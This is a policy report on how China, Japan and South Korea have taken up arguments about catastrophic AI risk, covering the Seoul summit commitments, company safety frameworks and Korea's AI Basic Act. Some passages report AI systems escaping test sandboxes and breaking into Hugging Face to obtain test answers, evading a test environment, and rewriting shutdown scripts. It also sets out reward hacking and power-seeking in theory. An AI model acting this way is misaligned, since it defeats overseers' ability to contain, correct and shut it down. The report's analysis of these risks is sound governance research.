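# How China, Japan and South Korea have received arguments about catastrophic AI risk

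## The argument, the words for it and how to judge its reception

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or damage on the scale of a major disaster. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the worry in the early decades of computing. In recent years its best-known advocates have been scientists in Western countries. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, noted that for most of the preceding five years it was unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared this worry.

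China, Japan and South Korea all develop advanced AI, and between 2024 and 2026 all three adopted laws, national plans or official frameworks for it. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe reached them through international meetings such as the Seoul summit of May 2024, through press reports and translated forecasts, and in 2026 through two events at American companies. Officials, companies and journalists could accept the argument, recast it as a different concern, reject it or ignore it. To tell these responses apart, we need to state the argument clearly and read key terms carefully, since the Chinese word for "safety" also means "security".

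### The argument step by step

The argument starts with the growing capability of AI. Developers are building agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of scientists, the time for which agents can work alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Some versions of the argument add recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same, until ability rises so fast that people have little time to correct mistakes. This rise is usually called an intelligence explosion.

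The next claim, called misalignment, is that a system's goals may differ from the ones its developers intended. Developers train modern systems by rewarding certain behaviour rather than writing out goals line by line, and the reward may not match what they wanted. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a well-chosen reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

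A capable system with an unintended goal would have a reason to resist correction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained why in 2012, calling the idea instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many different systems are likely to pursue them. These aims include acquiring money and computing power, and staying switched on, because a system cannot finish its task after a shutdown. On this view a misaligned system might give false information, hide what it is doing or try to prevent people from turning it off.

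If such resistance succeeds, people lose control. The international report defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This requires a system that is able to undermine control, tends to use its abilities that way, and has been deployed with enough access to do harm. Some experts think the result could be human extinction. Others find the scenario implausible because they expect that systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes slower and less dramatic routes, in which people deliberately release a highly independent system or AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

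The philosopher Joe Carlsmith states the argument in six premises, and Thorstad treats this version as the leading one. The first two premises are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful systems that act on plans, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. The other four are that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, that some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people, that the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power, and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe.

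Thorstad objects that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it does not follow that the agent will seek power, let alone seek it to the point of disempowering everyone. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, because fairness, the law and other people's welfare matter too. Thorstad adds that language models show a good grasp of morality, so the crude literal-mindedness of the tomato-watering agent is a poor guide to how they will behave. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that the usefulness of self-preservation does not by itself imply that an agent will resist shutdown to a catastrophic degree. These objections bear on how likely the outcome is but do not show that it is impossible.

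Some advocates make the argument without appealing to misaligned AI goals. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Fourteen chains, from 12 speakers, run through misalignment to extinction or catastrophic harm. In another six, four speakers argue from the gap in intelligence alone that people cannot control or negotiate with something that can predict and exploit them. This matters for judging reception because someone can accept that humans may lose control of AI without mentioning alignment.

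### Misuse, ordinary harms and foreign dependence

Documents on AI risk usually include the argument alongside discussion of other dangers, and the simplest way to separate the dangers is to ask where each one comes from.

Misuse is harm that people cause with a system that does what they want, as when a criminal uses a model to attack a bank. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which those who controlled an obedient AGI (an AI that matches people across most intellectual work) could use it to take control of humanity. Better alignment does not remove that danger and may make it worse. The two problems can overlap, since a person could instruct a system to escape control, but they call for different remedies.

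Bias, deepfakes and wrong answers are ordinary harms in the sense that they already happen and don't require a system to evade anyone. A Chinese-led classification, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), draws the line in much the same place. Published in November and written by a group based mainly at Renmin University and a Beijing safety institute, it sorts the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and the systems built on them, into five classes. Three of them, misuse and crime, information integrity, and critical systems, have already caused considerable real harm. A fourth covers effects on employment, education and the like. The last, "Catastrophic and Existential Risks", principally involves loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The spread of dangerous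 capabilities includes some misuse, so this class overlaps with misuse and crime.

Dependence on foreign technology is even less related to the argument about catastrophic risk, though the Chinese terms are similar. In 2025 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that China must build AI hardware and software that is 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*), "independent and controllable". A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech read this as a direct response to the threat of falling behind and to American export policy. Control here means Chinese control over supply. Sheehan makes a similar point about party leaders' long-standing call for AI that is safe or secure, reliable and controllable, where the context suggested national security and sovereign control more than the technical safety of the systems. *Kekong* shares its second character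 with *shikong* (失控), the word for loss of control, but the two concerns are separate, since a model built entirely from domestic parts can still resist shutdown.

### The words in three languages

| English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 安全 (*anquan*) | 安全性 (*anzensei*) | 안전, 안전성 (*anjeon*, *anjeonseong*) |
| Security | 安全 (*anquan*) | セキュリティ (*sekyuriti*) | 보안 (*boan*) |
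| Alignment | 对齐 (*duiqi*) | アライメント (*araimento*) | 정렬 (*jeongnyeol*) |
| Loss of control | 失控 (*shikong*) | 制御不能 (*seigyo funō*) | 통제 상실 (*tongje sangsil*) |
| Superintelligence | 超级智能 (*chaoji zhineng*) | 超知能 (*chōchinō*) | 초지능 (*chojineung*) |

Of the three languages, only Chinese has the same everyday word, *anquan* (安全), in both of the first two rows. The party's resolution of July 2024, from a leadership meeting known as the Third Plenum, contains the sentence 加强网络安全体制建设，建立人工智能安全监管制度. Bit Wise prints it beside the official English version in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. In the official version, the first *anquan* becomes part of "cybersecurity" and the second becomes "safety", so the party promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". It would be just as correct to use "security" both times and say that China will strengthen cybersecurity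 and set up a system to supervise AI security. "Safety" suggests AI systems that go wrong, while "security" suggests hackers, leaks and forbidden content.

Grammar alone cannot determine what the word means here, so readers have to rely on context. Sheehan observes that the clause appears in a subsection on public safety, after disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, while the resolution covers AI-generated content in a separate section. This placement suggests that "safety" refers to large-scale threats to the public. It does not prove that the drafters had loss of control in mind, and an official explainer published afterwards covered employment, privacy and international norms.

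Other texts point the opposite way. Alex Colville of the China Media Project examined a standard that China's internet regulator issued in 2025 in the name of AI *anquan*. It requires developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and puts violations of "core socialist values" at the top of its list of 31 risks. Some documents use both senses. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) translates Chinese requirements for generative AI under which providers must be cautious with models able to deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves. The same requirements list incitement against the socialist system as a main risk. Translators do not agree on how to translate *anquan*. CSET's translator of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* chose "security" for most of the text and said so in a note,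 while ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* prints both words with a slash.

Japanese writers have less trouble separating safety from security. *AIのリスクと安全性* (村上, 2025), a set of slides by Murakami, the head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, uses *anzensei* for AI safety. The security company Trend Micro lists safety, ethics and *sekyuriti* (security) as separate concerns in *「AIのリスク」に対する世界の取り組みを理解する(後編)* (2025). National security has its own term, *anzen hoshō* (安全保障).

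Korean also distinguishes safety from security. Jin and Kim (진 and 김, 2024) use *boan* (security) for the threats from AI phishing and sexual deepfakes. But Yoo, Noh and Cho (유, 노 and 조), in *AI 안전의 개념과 범위*, complain that people use "AI safety" interchangeably with reliability, ethics, robustness and responsible AI, so a Korean document on safety may be about trustworthy products. Korean researchers use plain wording when they do mean the catastrophic argument. Yoo, Noh and colleagues (유, 노), at a state-funded software policy institute, report experts' warnings that superintelligence (*chojineung*) could bring loss of control (*tongje sangsil*) and threaten human existence, and they distinguish this from technical flaws and misuse.

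### Four outcomes and three weights

A government, company or newspaper takes up the argument when it names the AI system itself as the source of danger. It typically refers to systems that deceive their overseers, copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve themselves beyond human reach. It then proposes remedies that apply to the system, such as tests for dangerous abilities, limits at which development must stop, and a working way to turn the model off. The Chinese security engineer Fang Bingxing took up the argument in 2020 when he warned, in a passage that Wasil and Durgin quote, that AI systems might harm people to defend their own "right to survive". A call to keep AI "under human control", with no further detail, is weaker evidence because it could refer to preventing a system from escaping or, equally well, to requiring a doctor to approve each diagnosis.

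People recast the argument when they keep the warning about powerful AI but attribute the danger to criminals, hostile states, foreign suppliers or unwelcome content. This is usually clear from the remedy they propose. Someone who begins with the dangers of frontier AI and ends by proposing faster software repairs, content filters or domestic chips has answered a different problem, though that problem may be real.

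To dismiss the argument, an author has to state it and reject it, for example as science fiction, a sales tactic or a distraction from present harms (an objection that Sheehan reports from AI policy circles). A preference for growth does not by itself count as dismissal.

Silence is the hardest outcome to interpret. A text counts as leaving the argument out only if the subject would be expected there, as in a list of the risks of advanced AI or a response to a warning about them. A law on chip subsidies that never mentions superintelligence is not evidence of how the argument was received. Because one long document can contain several outcomes, the judgement applies to passages more than to whole texts.

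How much a statement about AI risk matters depends on whether it appears in a speech, a plan, a law or a company promise. A speech commits nobody to a particular act. In his 2025 remarks to the Politburo, Xi called for ensuring AI's "safety, reliability, and controllability" (CSET's translation) but did not define these terms. A plan gives ministries a task that outsiders can later check. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* records that in 2026 China's economic planning agency called for "accelerating the construction of an AI safety risk prevention and control framework". A legal duty sets out what a named class of people must do, usually with a penalty for those who do not. Company promises, such as those made in Seoul, are most like plans, since anyone can check whether they are kept but no court enforces them.

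Strongly worded documents are not always binding. China's science ministry published ethical norms in 2021 that called for AI to always remain under human control, but Sheehan classes them as soft law from a single ministry. The rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes that followed within about a year bound companies and required *anquan* evaluations, but their purpose was to stop politically sensitive or otherwise unlawful content.

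### Two events of 2026

On April 7, 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Its reason, given in *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to users with no commitment to safety. Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, all based in the United States, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws first. In October it opened a wider programme for vetted security professionals.

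Anthropic justified the restriction mainly by the risk of misuse, and the list of partners raised a question about access for governments elsewhere. A different episode raised the issue of loss of control. According to an AFP report in Japan Today, *Has AI become too powerful to control?*, Anthropic's head of model safety received an email in early April from Mythos, which was then being tested, telling him that it was on the internet, although its developers had originally isolated it.

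The July event fits the argument more closely. On July 16 Hugging Face, whose site developers use to share models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems (Willison 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). The public did not yet know whose model it was. On July 21 OpenAI (2026), the American developer of ChatGPT, said that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability in a closed environment, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models got out onto the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to obtain the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI deactivated the unreleased prototype involved.

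OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. This is misalignment in the same sense as the tomato case, because the models pursued the score on a test meant to measure skill. Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, told AFP that the models understood OpenAI did not want them to break out, "but they did it anyway". If Ladish is right, the breach weakens Thorstad's reply, because the models understood what people wanted and still did not respect it. The breach also makes part of the February international report out of date. That report had found that agents reliably failed at longer tasks, but this agent carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's count as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

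The breach was still well short of loss of control as the international report defines it, since people ended it within days. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated in August that current capabilities are insufficient for loss of control. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University offered a narrower reading, comparing test environments to laboratories that handle viruses, and wanted developers to treat them with the same care. By September, when the call to slow AI development came, officials and editors in Beijing, Tokyo and Seoul could describe the breach as a cyberattack, a laboratory accident or a failure of control, but they would be taking up the argument only if they chose the last description.

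## The Seoul summit of 2024 and the promises companies made there

South Korea and the United Kingdom chaired the AI Seoul Summit on May 21 and 22, 2024. Leaders issued a declaration, ministers issued a longer statement, and sixteen companies signed safety promises. Japan and South Korea joined both government texts and China joined neither, though a Chinese developer was among the sixteen companies. The companies' promises had a deadline of February 2025, so anyone can check whether the companies kept them.

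### What leaders and ministers signed

The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration on the first day. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", backed the creation of AI safety institutes and took note of the companies' promises. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) does not discuss loss of control. Its closest reference is to "the broad range of risks from AI". An annex on cooperation in safety science, which Japan and South Korea also joined, is just as general. Because the summit grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, one would expect the leaders' text to address loss of control, so its absence counts as an omission.

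Ministers went much further the next day. In a statement from 27 countries and the European Union, they recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Their examples included a model getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, and copying or adapting itself without explicit human approval. The word "propensity" matters because it covers what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The ministers also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly capable agents, and dealt with chemical and biological weapons in a separate paragraph.

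Japan and South Korea took up the argument in May 2024, at least on paper. The ministers' statement treats the AI system itself as the source of danger, and its remedies also apply to the system: outside evaluations, meaningful human oversight, and thresholds beyond which the risk would be severe unless reduced. The statement is weak as a commitment, since the ministers mostly "recognize" and "acknowledge", and they asked for more empirical data on agents. Their firmest promise was an "ambition" to develop proposals on thresholds before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

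China did not join the ministers' statement, according to the law firm Freshfields in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. That is poor evidence of what Beijing thought of the argument about catastrophic risk. Four months after the summit, a framework drawn up under China's internet regulator described future AI that might copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

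### The eight clauses

The companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary text with eight numbered clauses. Every signatory promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the French summit. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Under clause I, companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Early assessment matters for loss of control because a model can cause trouble before release, as an OpenAI prototype did in July 2026.

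Under Clause II, the core of the document, a company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" without adequate measures. It also monitors how close its models are to those thresholds, explains how it chose them and gives specific examples. Clause III covers the measures, such as changing how the system behaves or protecting its weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) from theft.

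Under Clause IV, a company whose model reaches a risk threshold continues developing and deploying it only if the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose, for example, that a company decides a model is intolerable if it copies itself onto outside servers in more than 5% of trials. A new model does so in 8%. The company retrains it, tests it again and gets 3%, so it may release the model. If the company had been unable to bring the rate down to 5%, it would have had to withhold the model and, in the extreme, stop developing it.

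In the other clauses, which concern accountability, companies promise to keep improving their methods (V) and to assign staff and money to the work (VI). They also promise to publish how they are carrying it out (VII), unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They will share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments, and explain what part, if any, outsiders play in judging the risks (VIII).

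The commitments never mention loss of control. They refer to "severe risks" without listing any, and clause I refers to "foreseeable use and misuse", so a company could write a framework entirely about weapons and still meet the commitments. The definition of frontier AI also covers only general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company whose models trail the leaders can argue that it has promised very little.

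Two of the sixteen original signatories were Korean: Naver, which runs a search engine and develops its own AI, and Samsung Electronics. One, Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai), was Chinese, and none was Japanese. The UK government added organisations to its official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, on February 7, 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic. That made twenty signatories, three of them Chinese. Japan's government had accepted that models might evade oversight, but no Japanese developer had joined the commitments to test for severe risks and publish the rules for doing so.

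### Naver's test, and what replaced it

By December 2025 twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. Naver was the only one from China, Japan or South Korea.

Naver took up the argument in its 2024 framework, which divided the dangers into misuse and loss of control, and defined loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species" (NAVER, 2024). The company said it took this risk seriously and would look for warning signs.

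Naver's framework sorts AI into three classes. The first, "hyper-scale" systems, has no evaluation cycle. The second, frontier systems, has the highest capabilities that exist now or will exist within a few years. Naver would test these systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had risen sixfold. Performance is hard to express as a single number, so Naver suggested using the amount of computing as an indicator. Naver would decide later on an evaluation cycle for the third class, "future AI".

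For example, suppose Naver tests a model on March 1 that took 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The next test is due on June 1, or earlier if a successor reaches six times that figure, 1.2 × 10²⁵. If Naver finishes a successor on April 1 that took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a 7.5-fold increase, it tests at once. A successor that took 1 × 10²⁵, a fivefold increase, can wait until June.

The sixfold rule therefore matters only for sudden jumps. Steady growth would have to reach a factor of six every quarter, or 6⁴ = 1,296 in a year, before the rule brought a test forward. If computing grew sixfold in a year, it would increase by about 57% between quarterly tests, and the three-month schedule would set the date of every test. Three months is a short interval, so this isn't a flaw. But the rule applies only to models that Naver classes as frontier AI, and the framework does not place Naver's own HyperCLOVA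 X models in any of the three classes.

A greater weakness is that Naver specified when it would test but not what result would make it stop. Under its matrix for misuse, it would not deploy a special-purpose system that also had a high need for safeguards. For loss of control, it promised to examine whether the risk rose as systems advanced, but it did not set the kind of threshold clause II requires. It also did not describe any condition under which it would halt development, although clause IV does.

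On July 7, 2026, Naver published a replacement, *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which does not mention loss of control and drops the quarterly test and the sixfold rule. The new version builds on "the misuse risks" of the earlier one. It defines nine categories of risk by combining three groups to protect (users, members of society and the AI service ecosystem) with three things to protect (life and physical safety, economic value, and freedom from unjust discrimination). It has no separate category for a model that deceives its overseers, and would cover such a model only if it injured someone, caused a financial loss or led to discrimination.

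Naver now reviews a service according to its field, how widely it is used and its likely impact, and a large jump in a model's ability no longer prompts a test by itself. High-impact services in fields specified in South Korea's AI Basic Act receive the strictest treatment, which is an impact assessment before launch and continuing evaluation afterwards.

Song Dae-seop, who leads Naver's AI safety policy, explained the change at a forum in Seoul on July 8. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reports Song's view that making a single model safe is no longer enough, because Naver combines various models in services that tens of millions of people use. That is a good reason to add checks on services but a poor one to drop the check on models, particularly as Naver is introducing agents that it says "autonomously reason and act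 within the scope delegated by users". Naver promises to examine risks that "need to be newly defined" as agents spread, but it had already defined the most serious one in 2024. It left out the argument it had taken up that year, though without rejecting it, nine days before Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in.

### Samsung and Zhipu

Samsung published a document by the deadline, but it covered a different subject. On its *AI Ethics* page, Samsung states that announcing its framework around the Paris summit of February 2025 fulfilled its commitments under the "Seoul AI Business Pledge". The page does not mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

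Samsung's five-page *AI Safety Framework* covers on-device AI, meaning models that run inside consumer electronics. Samsung assesses every model, regardless of its capabilities, for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and staff simulate attacks on it. If they find a weakness, developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one, and the evaluators plan a further test. Samsung set no thresholds for severe risk and did not discuss loss of control. For this reason, METR's tracker, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists the document separately from the published frontier policies and describes it as an on-device framework.

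Samsung can fairly argue that a small model in a phone or a washing machine is not frontier AI, so the Seoul text does not cover it. But then Samsung's framework, which turns a promise about severe risks into quality control for products, cannot be the one it promised in Seoul.

METR's tracker lists Zhipu among six signatories without a framework, along with MiniMax and 01.AI, so none of the three Chinese signatories had kept this part of the promise. This had not visibly changed by July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks. The institute is an American non-profit that grades AI developers. Without a framework from Zhipu, there is no definition of loss of control or trigger to examine.

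The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute close to the government, did test Zhipu's models. In July 2025 it evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, including four of Zhipu's. It placed one in its lowest risk class, three in the next and nine in the middle, as ChinAI reports in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, and rated the other two high risk. One of its concerns was how often the models helped non-professionals produce complete attack code, which is a misuse risk. CAICT made most of its results anonymous, so readers cannot tell how Zhipu's models did.

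### The Chinese commitments and the Shanghai framework

In December 2024, before the Seoul deadline, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They included Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, none of which had signed in Seoul. Zhipu and 01.AI signed both sets of commitments.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found similar language in the two sets of promises on red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find weaknesses), openness about what models can do, and internal safety organisation. It does not list thresholds or a promise to stop among the parallels. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes passages in which companies promise to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, including with "alignment checks",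 and fix the problems they find. In these passages, the companies do not name a level of danger at which they would hold a model back.

The Chinese commitments touch on loss of control only vaguely. In the sixth commitment of *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, AGORA's English version, companies promise to research "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in agents and in AI that operates robots. "Uncontrollable elements" could equally mean an agent that resists shutdown or a robot arm that swings the wrong way. An update in July 2025, which five more companies signed, added a call for closer assessment of how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse, but the update added nothing about loss of control.

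The Chinese document closest to the Seoul design is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, released in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line adds protection and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on the model's release or further development.

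The framework takes up the argument explicitly, with detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Under it, developers predict a model's abilities from its planned size, test the model before release, and keep monitoring it afterwards. In biology, for example, one red line is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents, which developers check for with standard question sets such as WMDP-Bio. The framework's structure closely follows clauses I to IV, but the laboratory and Concordia AI wrote it as a template for others to adopt, and it is not binding on any company.

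### Do Chinese companies publish safety policies?

*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the most pointed criticism of Chinese developers. According to the post, "not one of the leading Chinese companies has published a safety policy", and DeepSeek did no documented safety testing before publicly releasing the weights of its V3.2 model. METR's lists from the same period support the claim about policies.

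A later count by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, covered published test results rather than policies. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. As China Economic Review reported in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), 31 releases had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813. The total must include many older models too weak to be dangerous, so 3.6% probably understates how often companies report on their strongest systems. Companies may also have tested in private. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek reportedly checked its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the results. Private tests may make a model safer, but outsiders cannot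 use them to judge it. Public results matter more as models improve. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, evaded a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reported.

One reply is that Chinese companies need voluntary policies less because they answer to regulators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) partly supports this, finding that binding rules on labelling and incident reporting, together with voluntary national standards, gave Chinese firms "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators. Since 2023, China has also required providers of public chatbots able to influence opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The Seoul commitments don't compel companies to do either. But Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, conclude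 that the Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. They want regulators to make frontier safety policies compulsory.

A published policy proves little by itself. When the Future of Life Institute checked the Seoul promises in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), it could not tell how far two of five American signatories had carried theirs out. Its 2026 index describes company frameworks as having "weak teeth". Still, critics can hold a company to even a weak policy, and Zhipu has not published one.

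On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its AI risk management policy, making the claim that no leading Chinese company has such a policy out of date. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but its policy accepts the argument behind them as stated and follows them more closely than anything from Samsung or Zhipu. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, as Yicai Global reported in *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, according to Liu (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. DeepSeek also distinguishes a model's ability to deceive from its inclination to do so, much as the ministers did in Seoul with "capability or propensity".

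Before it releases a model's weights, DeepSeek compares the model with its rivals in each of the four areas and assigns it a tier:

| Tier | Ability in a given risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce risk, approval by an ethics committee |
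| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, approval by the committee |

The comparison is separate for each area because a model that is mediocre overall could still lead in, say, large-scale persuasion. DeepSeek will also test models without the filters it uses on its own website, since downloaded copies don't include them. In a Concordia AI evaluation from about a week earlier, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the filters on and in 40% without them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews. The policy also refers to red-line categories from the second version of the Shanghai framework, so at least one important company now uses that voluntary template.

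DeepSeek defends open weights by arguing that they let defenders run strong models on their own machines. Hugging Face provided a good example in July, when it used Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in after finding more restricted American models less useful.

DeepSeek's tiers measure a model against its rivals rather than against a fixed level of danger, a weakness that clause II of the Seoul commitments was meant to avoid. If another company releases a more dangerous open-weight model, a DeepSeek model that would have been L2 becomes L1 and escapes the red-line analysis, even though the model itself has not changed. For the higher tiers, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement without fixed numbers. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek will state in each model's documentation which risks it evaluated and why it released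 the model. But it has not committed to publishing the full safety-margin analyses for its most capable systems, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether it keeps its promises.

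## South Korea's AI Basic Act and the drive for homegrown models

South Korea's AI Basic Act, the country's first general law on AI, took effect on January 22, 2026. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit. Naver and Samsung can change the safety frameworks they wrote for themselves, but the Act binds companies that offer AI on the Korean market. Any legal version of the ministers' 2024 warning about models that evade human oversight would therefore most likely be in this Act.

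The Act's purposes, set out in Article 1, include protecting human rights and dignity and strengthening national competitiveness (CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). Competitiveness gets more of the text, with 17 articles in the chapter on technology and industry and ten in the chapter on ethics and trust (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). Yang (양, 2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, similarly describes the Act as a mixture of European rights protection and American industrial promotion that leans towards promotion.

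The Act's main safety duties depend either on how people use a system or on how much computing went into training it. A single system can fall under both sets of rules, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out. AI used for national defence or security is exempt.

### High-impact AI

Under the Act, AI is high-impact if it operates in one of ten listed fields and could significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights. The fields include energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices, transport, hiring, lending and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add others by decree.

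Companies must check before launch whether a product qualifies as high-impact AI. The lawyer Lee Geun-woo explains the test in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026). A company first checks whether the AI is used in a listed field, whatever the company's own industry, so a car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI is in the hiring field. It then judges how serious the effect is, considering the scale and frequency of the risk, what a malfunction would do and how much people actually intervene. A program that corrects spelling in CVs would not qualify, but one that scores and ranks the applicants probably would. Lee warns that a manager's approval of the ranking doesn't exempt the program if the manager simply copies it.

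A company whose system qualifies must run a risk management plan, protect users, and publish contact details for whoever supervises the system. It must also prepare to explain the main criteria behind the system's results and to outline its training data. Lee advises companies that decide a system does not qualify to record their reasons, because otherwise they cannot prove that they checked.

These rules deal with ordinary harms. They require human supervision so that employers and officials don't approve automated decisions without thinking about them.

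The high-impact category may also cover almost no services. When the Act took effect, the government said that no domestic service yet qualified, although highly autonomous vehicles might in future, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That is hard to reconcile with Lee's example of the hiring system, and by September the ministry was revising its guidelines to clarify the criteria, the newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported. Many companies were asking instead about transparency duties such as labelling AI-generated content, which accounted for 212 of the 461 online enquiries that the ministry's help desk had received by then, according to Cho (조, 2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*.

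### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

Article 32 comes closer to the argument about catastrophic risk because it applies to the most powerful models whatever their use. The enforcement decree, which took effect with the Act, sets three conditions. As the software industry group BSA (2026) explains in a submission to the ministry, a system must meet all three:

- its cumulative training compute is at least 10²⁶ operations;
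- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it risks having a broad and grave effect on people's lives, physical safety and basic rights.

The ministry considered the American standard when it chose 10²⁶, according to its release on the *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*. A developer that meets the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the minister.

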